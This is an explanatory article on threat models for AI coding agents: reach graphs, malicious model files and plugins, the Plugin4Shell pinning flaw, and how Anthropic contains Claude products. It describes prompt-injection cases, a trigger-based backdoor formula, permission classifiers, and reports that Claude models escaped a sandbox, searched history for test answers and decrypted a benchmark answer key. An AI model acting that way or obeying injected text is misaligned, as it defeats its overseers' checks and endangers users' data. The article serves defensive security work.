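# Threat models for AI agents that run code: what a compromised model or tool output can reach

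## What a threat model for an agent states

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that acts on the model's output, for example by opening a file, running a test or sending data to a server. An agent on a developer's laptop often has the same access as the developer, including stored passwords and the network connection, so an error or a manipulation during a small task can damage things unrelated to it. A threat model is a designer's statement of what a system should protect, from whom, under which assumptions, and which dangers the designer has left out of scope. An operator needs one before deciding which files, accounts and services to connect to an agent.

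### From a proposed action to an effect

The harness is the software around the model. It builds the text that the model receives, runs the tools that the model requests and applies any permissions the operator has set. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model returns either a closing message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The request is only text and changes nothing on the computer by itself. The harness then runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a closing message.

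Tool output enters the same prompt as the user's request, so text written by a stranger can appear alongside the user's instructions. The harness's restrictions also don't cover every tool. Codex confines its built-in shell tool, but not the tools that users add through MCP servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to agents over a common protocol. Bolin notes that those tools have to enforce their own limits.

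*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's surroundings into three layers: the model's context, the harness, and the host's assets, which are files, credentials, running processes and outside destinations. It treats the harness as the natural place for checks because every action that originates with the model passes through it. But a check there covers only the call as the model wrote it. If the harness approves a command that runs a project's tests, the tests can start other processes or contact remote services, and the harness may have no record of what those do.

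### The parts of a threat model

Rescorla and Korver (2003) wrote in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for people who write internet standards, that a threat model should identify the threats of concern and explicitly rule others out of scope. The exclusions matter because an attacker with enough resources can break nearly any system. Their standard model of the internet assumes that the computers at either end are uncompromised and that the attacker controls the network between them. Threat models for agents usually assume instead that something hostile is already acting on the user's machine. Rescorla and Korver considered protection in that case extraordinarily difficult, but said a good design can limit the damage.

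A complete threat model names the assets, the adversary, the components the designer trusts, the boundaries where data or requests are checked, and what the model excludes. Two papers specify these parts for a coding agent on a developer's machine. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) puts the agent in a sandbox whose only exit is a connection to a broker, a separate program that checks every request for a file, a program or the network. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts the requests that an agent's tools make to the operating system and uses a second language model to decide those that fixed rules and earlier decisions do not settle.

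| Part | Commey | Joos and Pradel |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Files outside the project, sensitive files and repository settings inside it, control over what code runs and where data goes | System files, the user's data and credentials, control of the machine, third parties whom the machine could attack |
| Adversary | Controls the model, the harness and all code the agent writes or runs; may plant files in the project beforehand; knows the policy | Can add text to the prompt, supply a malicious tool, plant scripts on the machine or tamper with the repository |
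| Trusted components and people | Operating-system kernel and its sandbox, the broker, the author of the policy, the person who approves requests | Kernel, installed system tools, harness, model provider, user |
| Boundary | The connection between the sandboxed agent and the broker | Every system call and network request that a tool makes |
| Exclusions | Flaws in the kernel or sandbox, covert channels, secrets hidden in permitted traffic, a reviewer whom a misleading description persuades, attacks that merely disable the broker, files already present that developer tools run on their own | Manipulation of the model as such, harmless departures from the task, attacks that do not involve the agent |

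Commey's threat model covers an attacker who has replaced the harness, while Joos and Pradel's does not. Exclusions also affect how to interpret results. Two of Commey's 74 attacks succeeded, both by encoding a secret in traffic to a destination that the policy allowed, which the threat model explicitly excludes. The system held another 14 for a human reviewer, so their outcome depends on a person whom the threat model assumes to be reliable.

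The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the security claims to hold. Designers try to keep it small enough to inspect. Commey counts 3,164 lines of trusted code, excluding the kernel and the outside libraries that the code uses. Such counts can mislead. Zhang and colleagues leave most of the harness out of their trusted computing base, but they acknowledge that their design still depends on the harness to intercept calls and deliver genuine approvals.

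Researchers disagree about whether the model belongs in the trusted computing base. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights but also describes the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation. This description is fair, since altered weights would harm most agents, but a designer who builds on it can guarantee nothing about a malicious model. *LACUNA* (2026), a design in which a compiler checks an agent's code before it runs, trusts the compiler, the runtime and the surrounding program, but not the model or anything the model writes.

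### Three starting points

Harm can come from a model that is malicious because of its training or tampered weights, or from an honest model misdirected by someone else's text. It can also come from one of the model's tools, even if the model behaves well throughout.

Prompt injection happens when a model treats text in a document, web page or tool output as an instruction and follows it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the assistant to approve it, and the assistant does. SQL injection exploits a similar confusion of data with commands in databases, and engineers fixed it by passing the two separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece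 of text from all the text so far. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

Filters help less as the attacks improve. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email read like routine office correspondence, and it succeeded against ChatGPT in half of the tests that used one particular user request. To catch such an email, a filter must in effect detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

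A compromised tool can do damage without influencing the model. In one of Joos and Pradel's test cases, the agent trusted a tool that checked whether a code change was well formed. The tool performed the check but also deleted a system file that holds group passwords. The agent's transcript did not show the deletion. Two defences that read only the transcript let the call through, and a third avoided it only because it refused 31 of 39 harmless calls and the agent never reached the harmful one. A monitor that watched events on the machine flagged the deletion, but only after the file was gone.

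In all these cases, the designer's question is what a component can reach, regardless of why it misbehaves. David C advises assuming that an attacker who can inject text has direct access to the agent's tools. Commey assumes an adversary who controls the agent as if an injection had completely succeeded. *LACUNA* starts with the mistakes of a benign model, but its guarantees are meant to hold for a hostile one too. What a component can reach may differ from one to another, since a tool that runs outside the sandbox starts with more access than the model inside it.

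The starting points still differ in how long an attack persists, which affects the defence. An injected instruction normally lasts for one session, unless the agent copies it into something durable. Dehghantanha's survey lists places where attacks can persist, including the working folder, the agent's long-term memory and, for a tampered dependency, the update channel. A malicious model is present in every session that uses the same weights.

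Attackers also differ in how quickly they can adapt. Someone who poisons a web page writes it in advance and will probably need several attempts, which is why David C recommends logging failed tool calls. A malicious model receives each refusal as it happens and can try another route at the next step. An honest model that has taken up an injected goal can do the same, so the difference is smaller than it first appears.

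A threat model also states what the adversary knows about the system. Codex's prompt describes its sandbox, its network access and the folders it may write to, so a model in that position, whether malicious or steered by an attacker, starts with a summary of its own restrictions. A compromised tool has access to the arguments of the call and whatever its own process can read. Commey assumes that the adversary knows the policy, as do Zhang and colleagues, and this is the safer assumption.

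### Reach as a graph

Reach is everything that a component can read, change or cause to run, directly or through other components. Engineers often call it the blast radius. A directed graph makes the idea exact. Let every program, folder, account and credential be a node, and draw an edge from x to y if either of these holds:

- x can read, change or command y;
- y runs what x writes.

The reach of x, written R(x), is the set of nodes that x has a path to. The direct reach, D(x), is the subset that x can itself read, change or command.

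Take a coding agent A in a sandbox that opens only one project folder, P. The developer has the same project open in an editor, and the editor's task runner, T, starts whatever commands a certain file in the folder lists. The task runner works under the user's account, U. That account can read a signing key, K, with which the developer vouches for new releases. The edges are:

- A → P, because the sandbox lets the agent read and change the folder;
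- A → T, because the task runner runs what the agent writes there;
- T → U, because tasks run with all the rights of the account;
- U → K, because the account can read the key.

So D(A) = {P}, while R(A) = {P, T, U, K}. An administrator who reads the sandbox's settings sees only one folder, but the path A → T → U → K leads to the key, even though every program works as intended and nobody has broken out of the sandbox. Removing a single edge changes the result, and the change depends on which edge is removed.

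| Edge removed | One way to remove it | R(A) afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A → T | Deny the agent write access to the task file | {P} |
| T → U | Run tasks in a sandbox limited to the project folder | {P, T} |
| U → K | Move the key to a machine that the account cannot use | {P, T, U} |

The last change protects the key but leaves the rest of the developer's account exposed. It also fails if the account can still request signatures from the other machine, because "command" counts as an edge just as "read" does.

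*Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, draws the distinction behind D and R. It calls direct access "permission" and the wider set of effects "authority". (Below, "authority" keeps a narrower sense, which is what a program may do through its own accounts, credentials, files and network access.) The paper also identifies a weakness in calculations based only on the arrangement of permissions, which is that they treat every program along the way as hostile. They can reliably rule an effect out, but otherwise they show only that it may be possible. For example, if an agent can only read a server's status page, the graph still has a path through the server to everything the server controls, even though reading the page doesn't give the agent the server's powers.

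A tighter answer requires knowing how the programs in between behave. For example, the agent can send requests to Commey's broker, which can change files, so a graph that treats the broker as hostile puts all those files within the agent's reach. A designer can exclude the files only by relying on the broker to refuse requests when it should, which is what makes the broker part of the trusted computing base. Leaving any edge out of the graph depends on a component trusted in the same way.

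### Confinement, least privilege and the confused deputy

These problems predate language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would suffice, but Lampson judged that impractical. The workable rule was that any program a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. The task runner in the example violates this rule because it executes the confined agent's commands but is not itself confined.

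Lampson also listed leaks that pass through legitimate channels. A service could encode a customer's data in the bill, which the service's owner is entitled to see. Restricting the bill's format might cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it would take far more effort. The two attacks that got past Commey's broker are leaks of this kind.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which Saltzer and Schroeder published two years after Lampson's paper, sets out the rule of least privilege: every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder paired it with complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object. They also asked an early version of the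 question about reach, which was whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. Answering it means finding out whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then who can change that, and so on.

Miller and Shapiro found the principle of least privilege ambiguous, because a program with minimal permissions can still cause large effects through other programs. How a program receives its arguments also affects how much access it needs. The Unix copy command receives the names of two files, so it must be able to open any file its user might name. A different command can do the same job with two files that the user's shell has already opened, and it needs access to nothing else. Coding agents mostly work like the copy command, because models produce names, such as paths, commands and web addresses.

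*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows how a program can misuse authority without ill intent. At the timesharing company Tymshare, a compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing records. A user gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the place to write its debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the billing records.

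The compiler had authority from two sources, its installer and its user, and no way to indicate which it was using. Narrower permissions would have saved the billing file but not solved the problem, because the user could have named the statistics file instead, which the compiler did need to write to. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a direct reference to each file the installer or user intended, with the right to write to that file attached. David C applies the diagnosis to language models and calls them "inherently confusable". A compiler can keep two references separate, but a model works from a single prompt that mixes instructions from the people it works for with instructions from strangers.

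### Two meanings of "capability"

Security researchers call Hardy's references capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to an object. AI researchers generally use the same word for what a model has the skill to do, such as finding a flaw in a program. Calling the first a "capability token" and the second an "ability" helps avoid confusion.

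A model's skill and its access vary independently. A weak model with an administrator's password can erase a laptop that a highly skilled model without credentials or tools cannot change. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, explains why capabilities in the security sense are useful for confinement. A capability in this sense is a token that both identifies a resource and grants access to it, and a program can pass a token only to another program that it can already contact. If no path connects a group of programs to the rest of the system, they cannot create one by passing tokens among themselves.

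### Supervising behaviour and limiting reach

Defences for agents either supervise behaviour or limit reach. In supervision, a person, classifier or monitor checks the agent's actions and stops the bad ones. Limits such as isolation, withheld credentials and enforced permissions make actions impossible, whatever the agent tries. On the example laptop, a supervisor would inspect each change to the task file before the editor could use it, while a limit would deny the agent write access to that file.

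Joos and Pradel's system mainly supervises the agent, using a second model to assess how necessary and safe a request is for the task. Across 340 attacks, it cut the success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. Commey's system mainly limits what the agent can do, but it also sends some requests to a reviewer, and such combinations are common. The results can't be used to rank the two systems because the attacks and assumptions differ. Supervision depends on a judge recognising a harmful action in time, while limiting the agent depends on a graph with no missing edges.

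OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules about who deserves a refund, expects some customers to lie, and uses the payment system to cap the amount.

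## Model files, plugins and skills that run code when loaded

Some model files, plugins and skills run code as soon as a program loads them, before the agent's model has produced any output. A monitor that checks the model's actions can't detect this code. The code's effects depend on what the loading program will execute and what that program can access.

### Pickle files and data-only formats

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produces. Python developers have often saved them with pickle, Python's built-in method for writing objects to a file. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and a small interpreter follows them when a program opens the file. Some of these instructions can call Python functions chosen by whoever wrote the file. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, warns that an attacker who controls the file can therefore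 run arbitrary code when the victim's program loads it.

In the graph of reach, let W be whoever can write the model file and L the program that loads it. A pickle file creates the edge W → L, because L runs any code that W puts in the file. On the example laptop, L runs under the developer's account, U, which can read the signing key, K. So R(W) includes L, U and K, even though the developer may think of the download as a table of numbers.

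Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, removes the edge W → L by design. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies them into memory and never calls a function named in the file. The format now belongs to the PyTorch Foundation. SecurityBrief UK describes its purpose as making the packaging of models safe, which is a narrower aim than making models safe.

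A loader is still a program that reads a stranger's file, so a bug in it can bring the edge back. Many models also come with Python files that define their structure and a configuration file that selects among them, and safetensors covers neither. Then there are the numbers, which can encode harmful behaviour that the model learned in training. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, separates such a backdoor from malware in the loading code and from malicious instructions in a plugin, because they leave different evidence and need different remedies. The paper describes a compromised agent by a rule with two cases:

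- p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 1
- p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 0

Here p is the probability that the agent takes action a, x is the current input, e is the environment (such as retrieved documents), m is the agent's memory and configuration, and h is the harness. T is the trigger that switches the agent from benign to malicious behaviour. A backdoor in the weights builds this switch into the model, but a plugin can produce the same switch through m or h without changing the weights. Since T can depend on x, e, m and h, testers who question a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave in a particular harness.

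However, weights cannot open a file or contact a server by themselves. Matsuoka points out that a model running locally without network access cannot send data out, whatever it learned in training. The harm from learned behaviour depends on the permissions the harness gives the model, whereas code in a pickle file runs with the loader's permissions as soon as the file is loaded.

### What the libraries promise, and how restricted loading has held up

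PyTorch is a widely used library for building and running models. The security policy shipped with its version 2.6.0 states that "running untrusted models is equivalent to running untrusted code". It recommends distributing weights and code separately, and it doesn't count the dangers in that part of the policy as vulnerabilities in PyTorch itself. In threat-modeling terms, the policy excludes these dangers, which leaves the risk with the person who loads the file.

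Hugging Face's *Security Policy* for Transformers, its library for downloading and running models, warns users that downloading artifacts uploaded by others exposes them to risk, and it strongly recommends the safetensors format. Users can also switch off the library's `trust_remote_code` setting to refuse any Python code that comes with a model.

Neither organisation promises that a stranger's model is harmless, but both provide a restricted way of loading one, which users have good reason to treat as a guarantee of safety. In PyTorch, this is the weights_only option, which limits what the pickle interpreter can do. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that in version 2.5.1 and earlier a model file could run commands even when users had turned this option on. The entry reproduces an advisory in which the researcher who reported the flaw notes that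 PyTorch's documentation had treated loading with the option as safe.

PyTorch fixed that flaw in version 2.6.0, and another appeared in January 2026. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) reports that a restricted loader failed to validate some of the instructions and sizes it read. A malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. Version 2.10.0 fixes this flaw.

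Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946* (2026) describes a flaw in how Transformers 5.2.0 loads LightGlue models. The loading code took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded model's own configuration file, so the model's author could grant a permission that the user had refused. Hardy's compiler had the same problem, because it could not distinguish its installer's authority from its user's.

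Researchers at Pluto Security found a separate way around the setting. Underhill (2026) reported in June, in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, that loading a malicious model was enough to run its code, which put cloud credentials, among other things, at risk. According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face had fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, which stops untrusted configuration values from reaching the affected code and asks for consent before loading outside components.

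CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a notice from a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes a third problem, in which Transformers fetched a model's Python files and saved them before it asked for consent. This flaw is milder than the others because saving a file does not run it. However, the stranger's code stays on the machine after the user has said no, and any program that later runs files from that folder could run it. One version of the notice ends the range of vulnerable releases at 5.8.1, while CERT/CC's machine-readable copy ends it at 5.16.1, so an administrator would be wise to assume the later number.

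Restricted loading is still far safer than unrestricted loading of a pickle file, which runs code by design. But it makes the loader part of the trusted computing base, and this loader has had to be fixed repeatedly in under two years.

### Plugins and skills

A plugin adds functions to an agent, as an extension does to a web browser. It can bundle scripts, commands, MCP servers and skills. A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts attached, that the agent reads when a task calls for it. A data-only format can't make plugins safe, because people install plugins to run them. A skill's instructions are also a risk, since a malicious skill is in effect a prompt injection that remains until someone removes it.

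According to Red Hat (2026), plugins for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code run without a sandbox, and every component inherits all of the user's permissions. One component can also start another. For example, a skill can invoke a command, which calls a script that connects to an MCP server. Reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever is in its repository at that moment, so a single malicious change reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

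The security company Air Security has published several counts of malicious or hijacked plugins and skills, the most detailed of which covers a campaign that began in late July 2026. An attacker copied nine popular skills, kept their functions intact and added a hidden Windows program that installs a password stealer. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that Air Security found 487 contaminated repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. In one fake plugin, the installation command started the hidden program. In another, the program started whenever the agent called the tool. Neither plugin required the model to choose a harmful action. Five of the fakes reached GitHub's list of trending projects with a combined 2,482 stars, which Air Security thinks the attacker probably bought.

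In a second investigation, Air Security identified 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers, and estimated that they reached 134,000 agents, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. In an earlier experiment, a plugin that Air Security built spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed.

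These figures show that attackers use this route and that a popular skill spreads widely. An operator can't use them to estimate how likely a randomly chosen skill is to be malicious, because they don't include the number of skills examined. The 487 repositories also represent fewer separate attacks, since many are copies of the same few fakes. An agent reached by a hijacked skill has not necessarily run malicious code. Air Security sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, so it benefits commercially if the problem looks large, but other researchers can inspect the repositories.

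### The pinning flaw in four coding agents

Plugin marketplaces try to prevent anyone from replacing a plugin's code after approval by pinning it. A reviewer approves one snapshot of the code, and the marketplace records the snapshot's hash, a 40-character identifier derived from its contents. The agent should then install exactly that snapshot, even if the plugin's owner later changes the repository.

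On 17 September 2026 Air Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI installed plugins. The agents requested the pinned snapshot of a plugin but never checked that they had received it (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit an ambiguity in Git, the program that fetches the code, to supply different code, and the agent would still report a clean installation of the approved version. Comparing the downloaded snapshot with the pinned one would have caught the substitution.

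Users relied on the marketplace's review, the marketplace relied on the agent to make that comparison, and the agent relied on Git to make it. A marketplace could not fix the flaw because the missing check belonged on users' machines. Plugins already in use were also at risk because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeated the faulty step. An attacker who had taken over a trusted plugin could wait for the marketplace to approve a new version and then substitute other code, with no action needed from the user.

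Two of the four vendors had fixed the flaw well before December 2026. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists the fixed versions as Claude Code 2.1.179, from June, and Codex 0.146.0, whose fix Air Security verified in August. Google confirmed that it would not fix Gemini CLI, which it is retiring in favour of a newer agent, Antigravity. Digital Matters had found no fix for Copilot as of 27 September. GitHub replied that its site blocks the kind of name the attack needs. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers counter that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts.

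The repairs were hard to notice. Anthropic's release notes for the corrected version don't mention the check, and Digital Matters found no advisory from any of the four vendors. An administrator who relies on release notes to decide when to update would have had no reason to install the corrected version quickly.

### What a pin leaves out

A working pin fixes only the code it names, and most programs also download other packages they depend on. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an MCP server pinned to one release on an administrator's workstation, which James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight examined. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handles cryptography. The tool that started the server did not use the project's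 list of exact dependencies and fetched the current versions each time it rebuilt the installation.

Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own laboratory. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetches packages from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or build. The sample is small and not random, but most users will install servers the recommended way.

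The remedy was to install each server once from a complete list of hashes, switch off update checks and start the installed copy directly. Corelight did this with five servers and started them 457 times over two weeks, and the installed packages never changed. However, switching off automatic updates blocks urgent fixes as well as hijacked releases. On one server, 40 packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. Someone therefore has to review the frozen list regularly. Lagermann checks for known vulnerabilities every night in the servers Lagermann maintains and updates them the next morning.

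### What each defence assumes

| Defence | What it assumes | What a malicious artifact can reach if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Format restriction | The loader has no exploitable bug and runs no accompanying code | Everything the loading program can reach |
| Scanning | The scanner recognises whatever the loader would run or the model would obey | Everything the loader or agent can reach |
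| Signing | The signer is honest, has checked the contents and has kept the signing key safe | The same, on every machine that accepts the signature |
| Pinning | The approved version is harmless, the pin covers its dependencies and the agent verifies it | The same, on every machine that installs the artifact |
| Isolation | The sandbox works, and nothing outside it runs what the artifact writes | The host, through the flaw or through the program that runs the output |

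Scanning is the weakest of these as a sole defence because it removes no edge from the graph. Like a monitor that checks actions, a scanner that checks files fails when an attacker finds something it doesn't recognise. In December 2025 The Hacker News' *PyTorch* page reported three critical flaws in Picklescan, a scanner for pickle files, that let malicious models through. On 26 November 2026 the skills directory skills.sh still offered one of the fake Claude Code plugins with passes from three separate scanners, all of which researchers at Trail of Bits had bypassed in June with simple techniques. Scanning does catch careless attackers with little effort, which is a reason to keep it alongside a stronger defence.

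Signing and pinning narrow W, the set of people whose code the loader will run, but that code can still reach everything the loader can. Format restriction cuts W → L, and isolation cuts L → U. Isolation is therefore the only defence in the table that still limits the damage when the other four fail.

How much an operator loses by isolating an artifact depends on what the artifact is for. A model file needs only a processor, memory and its own weights, so an operator can load it in a sandbox with no credentials or network access and lose very little. An MCP server is useful because of its access to other systems. Help Net Security reports that the MCP servers on the workstation Corelight studied contacted 11 management systems, including the firewall, over 1,600 times in one week. Blocking those connections would have made the servers useless. An operator can still withhold all other access,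 but a hijacked dependency would keep the access the server needs to do its job.

### Origin and safety

Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from, who made it and whether anyone has changed it since. A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key approved certain bytes, but not that the bytes are harmless or will stay harmless next to other files. The fake Claude Code plugins hid a renamed copy of the genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. The updater's signature would have passed a check, but the updater loaded a malicious library that the attacker had placed beside it.

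*Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for using a tool safely. The name must refer to the intended tool, the tool must match what the user wants, it must run with limited authority, and the code that loads must be the authenticated code. Provenance can support the first and last conditions, but it doesn't limit the tool's authority, and an authentic tool can still be wrong for the task. For example, models sometimes invent package names, and attackers register those names in advance. Such a package can have a perfect record of origin because the attacker is its author.

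Jiang and colleagues recommend that agents rely on cryptographic provenance when they run tools, rather than on the model's reading of a tool's description. This is sound because an attacker can write any description, but it doesn't cover every threat. They also discuss tools that work as advertised until a particular condition triggers hidden code, and a check of origin would pass such a tool. It would also pass a model whose developer unknowingly trained it on contaminated data, and the plugin that Air Security spread to 26,000 agents, which came from its real author throughout.

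Provenance is more useful once someone has discovered an attack. If an operator has recorded which version each machine loaded, it can find the machines that ran the bad version and rebuild them from an earlier copy. For this reason, Matsuoka counts provenance for an agent's stored memory and configuration among the most reliable controls, along with backups that the agent cannot alter and independent checks on authority.

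## Anthropic's limits on three Claude products

An isolated agent can do only the work its boundary allows. Anthropic has set different boundaries for three products that run on the same Claude models: claude.ai, a chat service that can also run code; Claude Code, a coding agent; and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account Anthropic published in May 2026, explains these choices and several failures that resulted from them.

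Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood. The possible damage keeps growing because people give agents more access as the agents become more useful. In mid-2025 Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but a year later its developers routinely used Claude with that much access.

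Supervising an agent's behaviour makes harm less likely, while limiting what it can reach caps the damage. If a credential never enters the sandbox, for example, nobody can extract it from there, whether the attempt starts with a careless user, an attacker or the model itself. A supervisor has to recognise all three, and they can look very different. Training also makes harm less likely without capping the damage, because it changes what a model tends to do but not what it can access.

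Anthropic limits its products partly because of how the models themselves behave. It reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes than less capable ones, but they are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

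### Three users and three boundaries

The table combines the May account, Anthropic's later documentation of the Claude Code sandbox, and its *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. The Cowork column describes the version that runs on the user's computer.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork (local) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed user | Anyone; the design requires no technical judgement | A developer who can read shell commands | An office worker who probably can't |
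| Isolation | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Operating-system sandbox around shell commands, if the user turns it on | Virtual machine with its own kernel |
| Files exposed | The session's temporary files, none on the user's computer | Most of the computer for reading; the working folder and a temporary folder for writing | Folders that the user connects |
| Credentials | None from the user's computer | Commands can read them unless the user blocks or masks them | Stay in the computer's keychain; the virtual machine gets a token for the session |
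| Permitted egress | Follows a network setting, which Enterprise customers start with switched off | No domains at first; a person or classifier can approve more | Approved destinations, including Anthropic's own service |

Because claude.ai runs code only on Anthropic's servers, its threat model is close to that of an ordinary cloud service. Anthropic has to protect its infrastructure from the code and its customers from one another. As a tradeoff, Claude can't work on the user's own files or keep a workspace from one session to the next.

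A coding agent is of little use without the developer's files, shell and network connection. Anthropic assumed that developers could judge a command before approving it, since they know the shell and already install strangers' packages several times a week. So at launch, Claude Code could read files freely but asked before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the prompts. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox, introduced in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Most commands run inside it without a prompt, which cut the number of prompts by 84%.

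This sandbox covers shell commands, but Claude's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code starts automatically at set moments) run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside, and a person, a classifier or an existing rule can approve the request. Administrators can turn off both the default fallback and these retries. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary".

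Asking for approval makes little sense when the user can't evaluate the request, so Anthropic gave Cowork a boundary that was always on and had no exceptions. The first version ran everything, including the harness, inside the virtual machine, so there was no privileged process outside it deciding which commands to confine. Claude Code has such a process outside its sandbox, and a persuasive injection or a tired user can get it to let a command run outside the sandbox.

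Anthropic later loosened this strict design because Cowork stopped working altogether whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude couldn't even help diagnose the fault. It moved the harness onto the host computer, and moved local MCP servers there too, partly because some of them had to communicate with other programs on the host. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs. That argument holds for the code, but file access in connected folders and web requests now depend on permission checks in the harness, so the trusted computing base has grown. A local MCP server also has whatever access the user's other programs have.

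Anthropic has since moved most of this work off the user's computer. By October 2026, Cowork ran new sessions by default in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers and kept local sessions for existing desktop installations. Anthropic says that the sandbox holds only tokens that expire within hours, that authorisations for connected services stay outside it, and that all outbound traffic passes through a proxy the sandbox can't reconfigure. But a cloud session can still use local folders and the browser while the desktop app is open, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. In the graph of reach, the agent's path to those folders now runs through the app.

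The user's skill matters in these designs because a boundary that allows exceptions depends on the judgement of whoever grants them. A strict boundary also hinders some users more than others. A developer behind a sealed virtual machine loses access to the tools and services their work needs, whereas someone who wants a folder of reports summarised loses very little. Anthropic considers it a failure to create too much friction for experts or to place too much trust in everyone else.

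### How well people supervise

Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is little evidence of how carefully they reviewed the prompts, since a careful user would also approve 93% if that share of the commands were harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the approval rate at 97% but reports that users rejected 39% of the work plans Claude presented. They were evidently willing to refuse when a decision needed thought. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

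Anthropic got stronger evidence from a controlled study, in which 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor did coding work with Claude. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

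Those testers were working in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, so a developer with a real database to lose might do better. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because it matches the loss of attention Anthropic had already seen among its customers. The result also weakens the assumption behind Claude Code's original design, since most of the testers approved the command even though they were professionals.

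### Approval by a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that checks actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes three routes for an action. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run immediately, as do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

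The classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons through the case and often allows the action. Both passes receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Claude's explanations therefore can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and hostile text in a web page has no direct route to the classifier. But the classifier also can't check whether Claude looked up the number of the job it is trying to cancel or made it up. A separate scan of tool output warns the agent when text looks like an injection. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and escalates to a person.

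Anthropic published these error rates:

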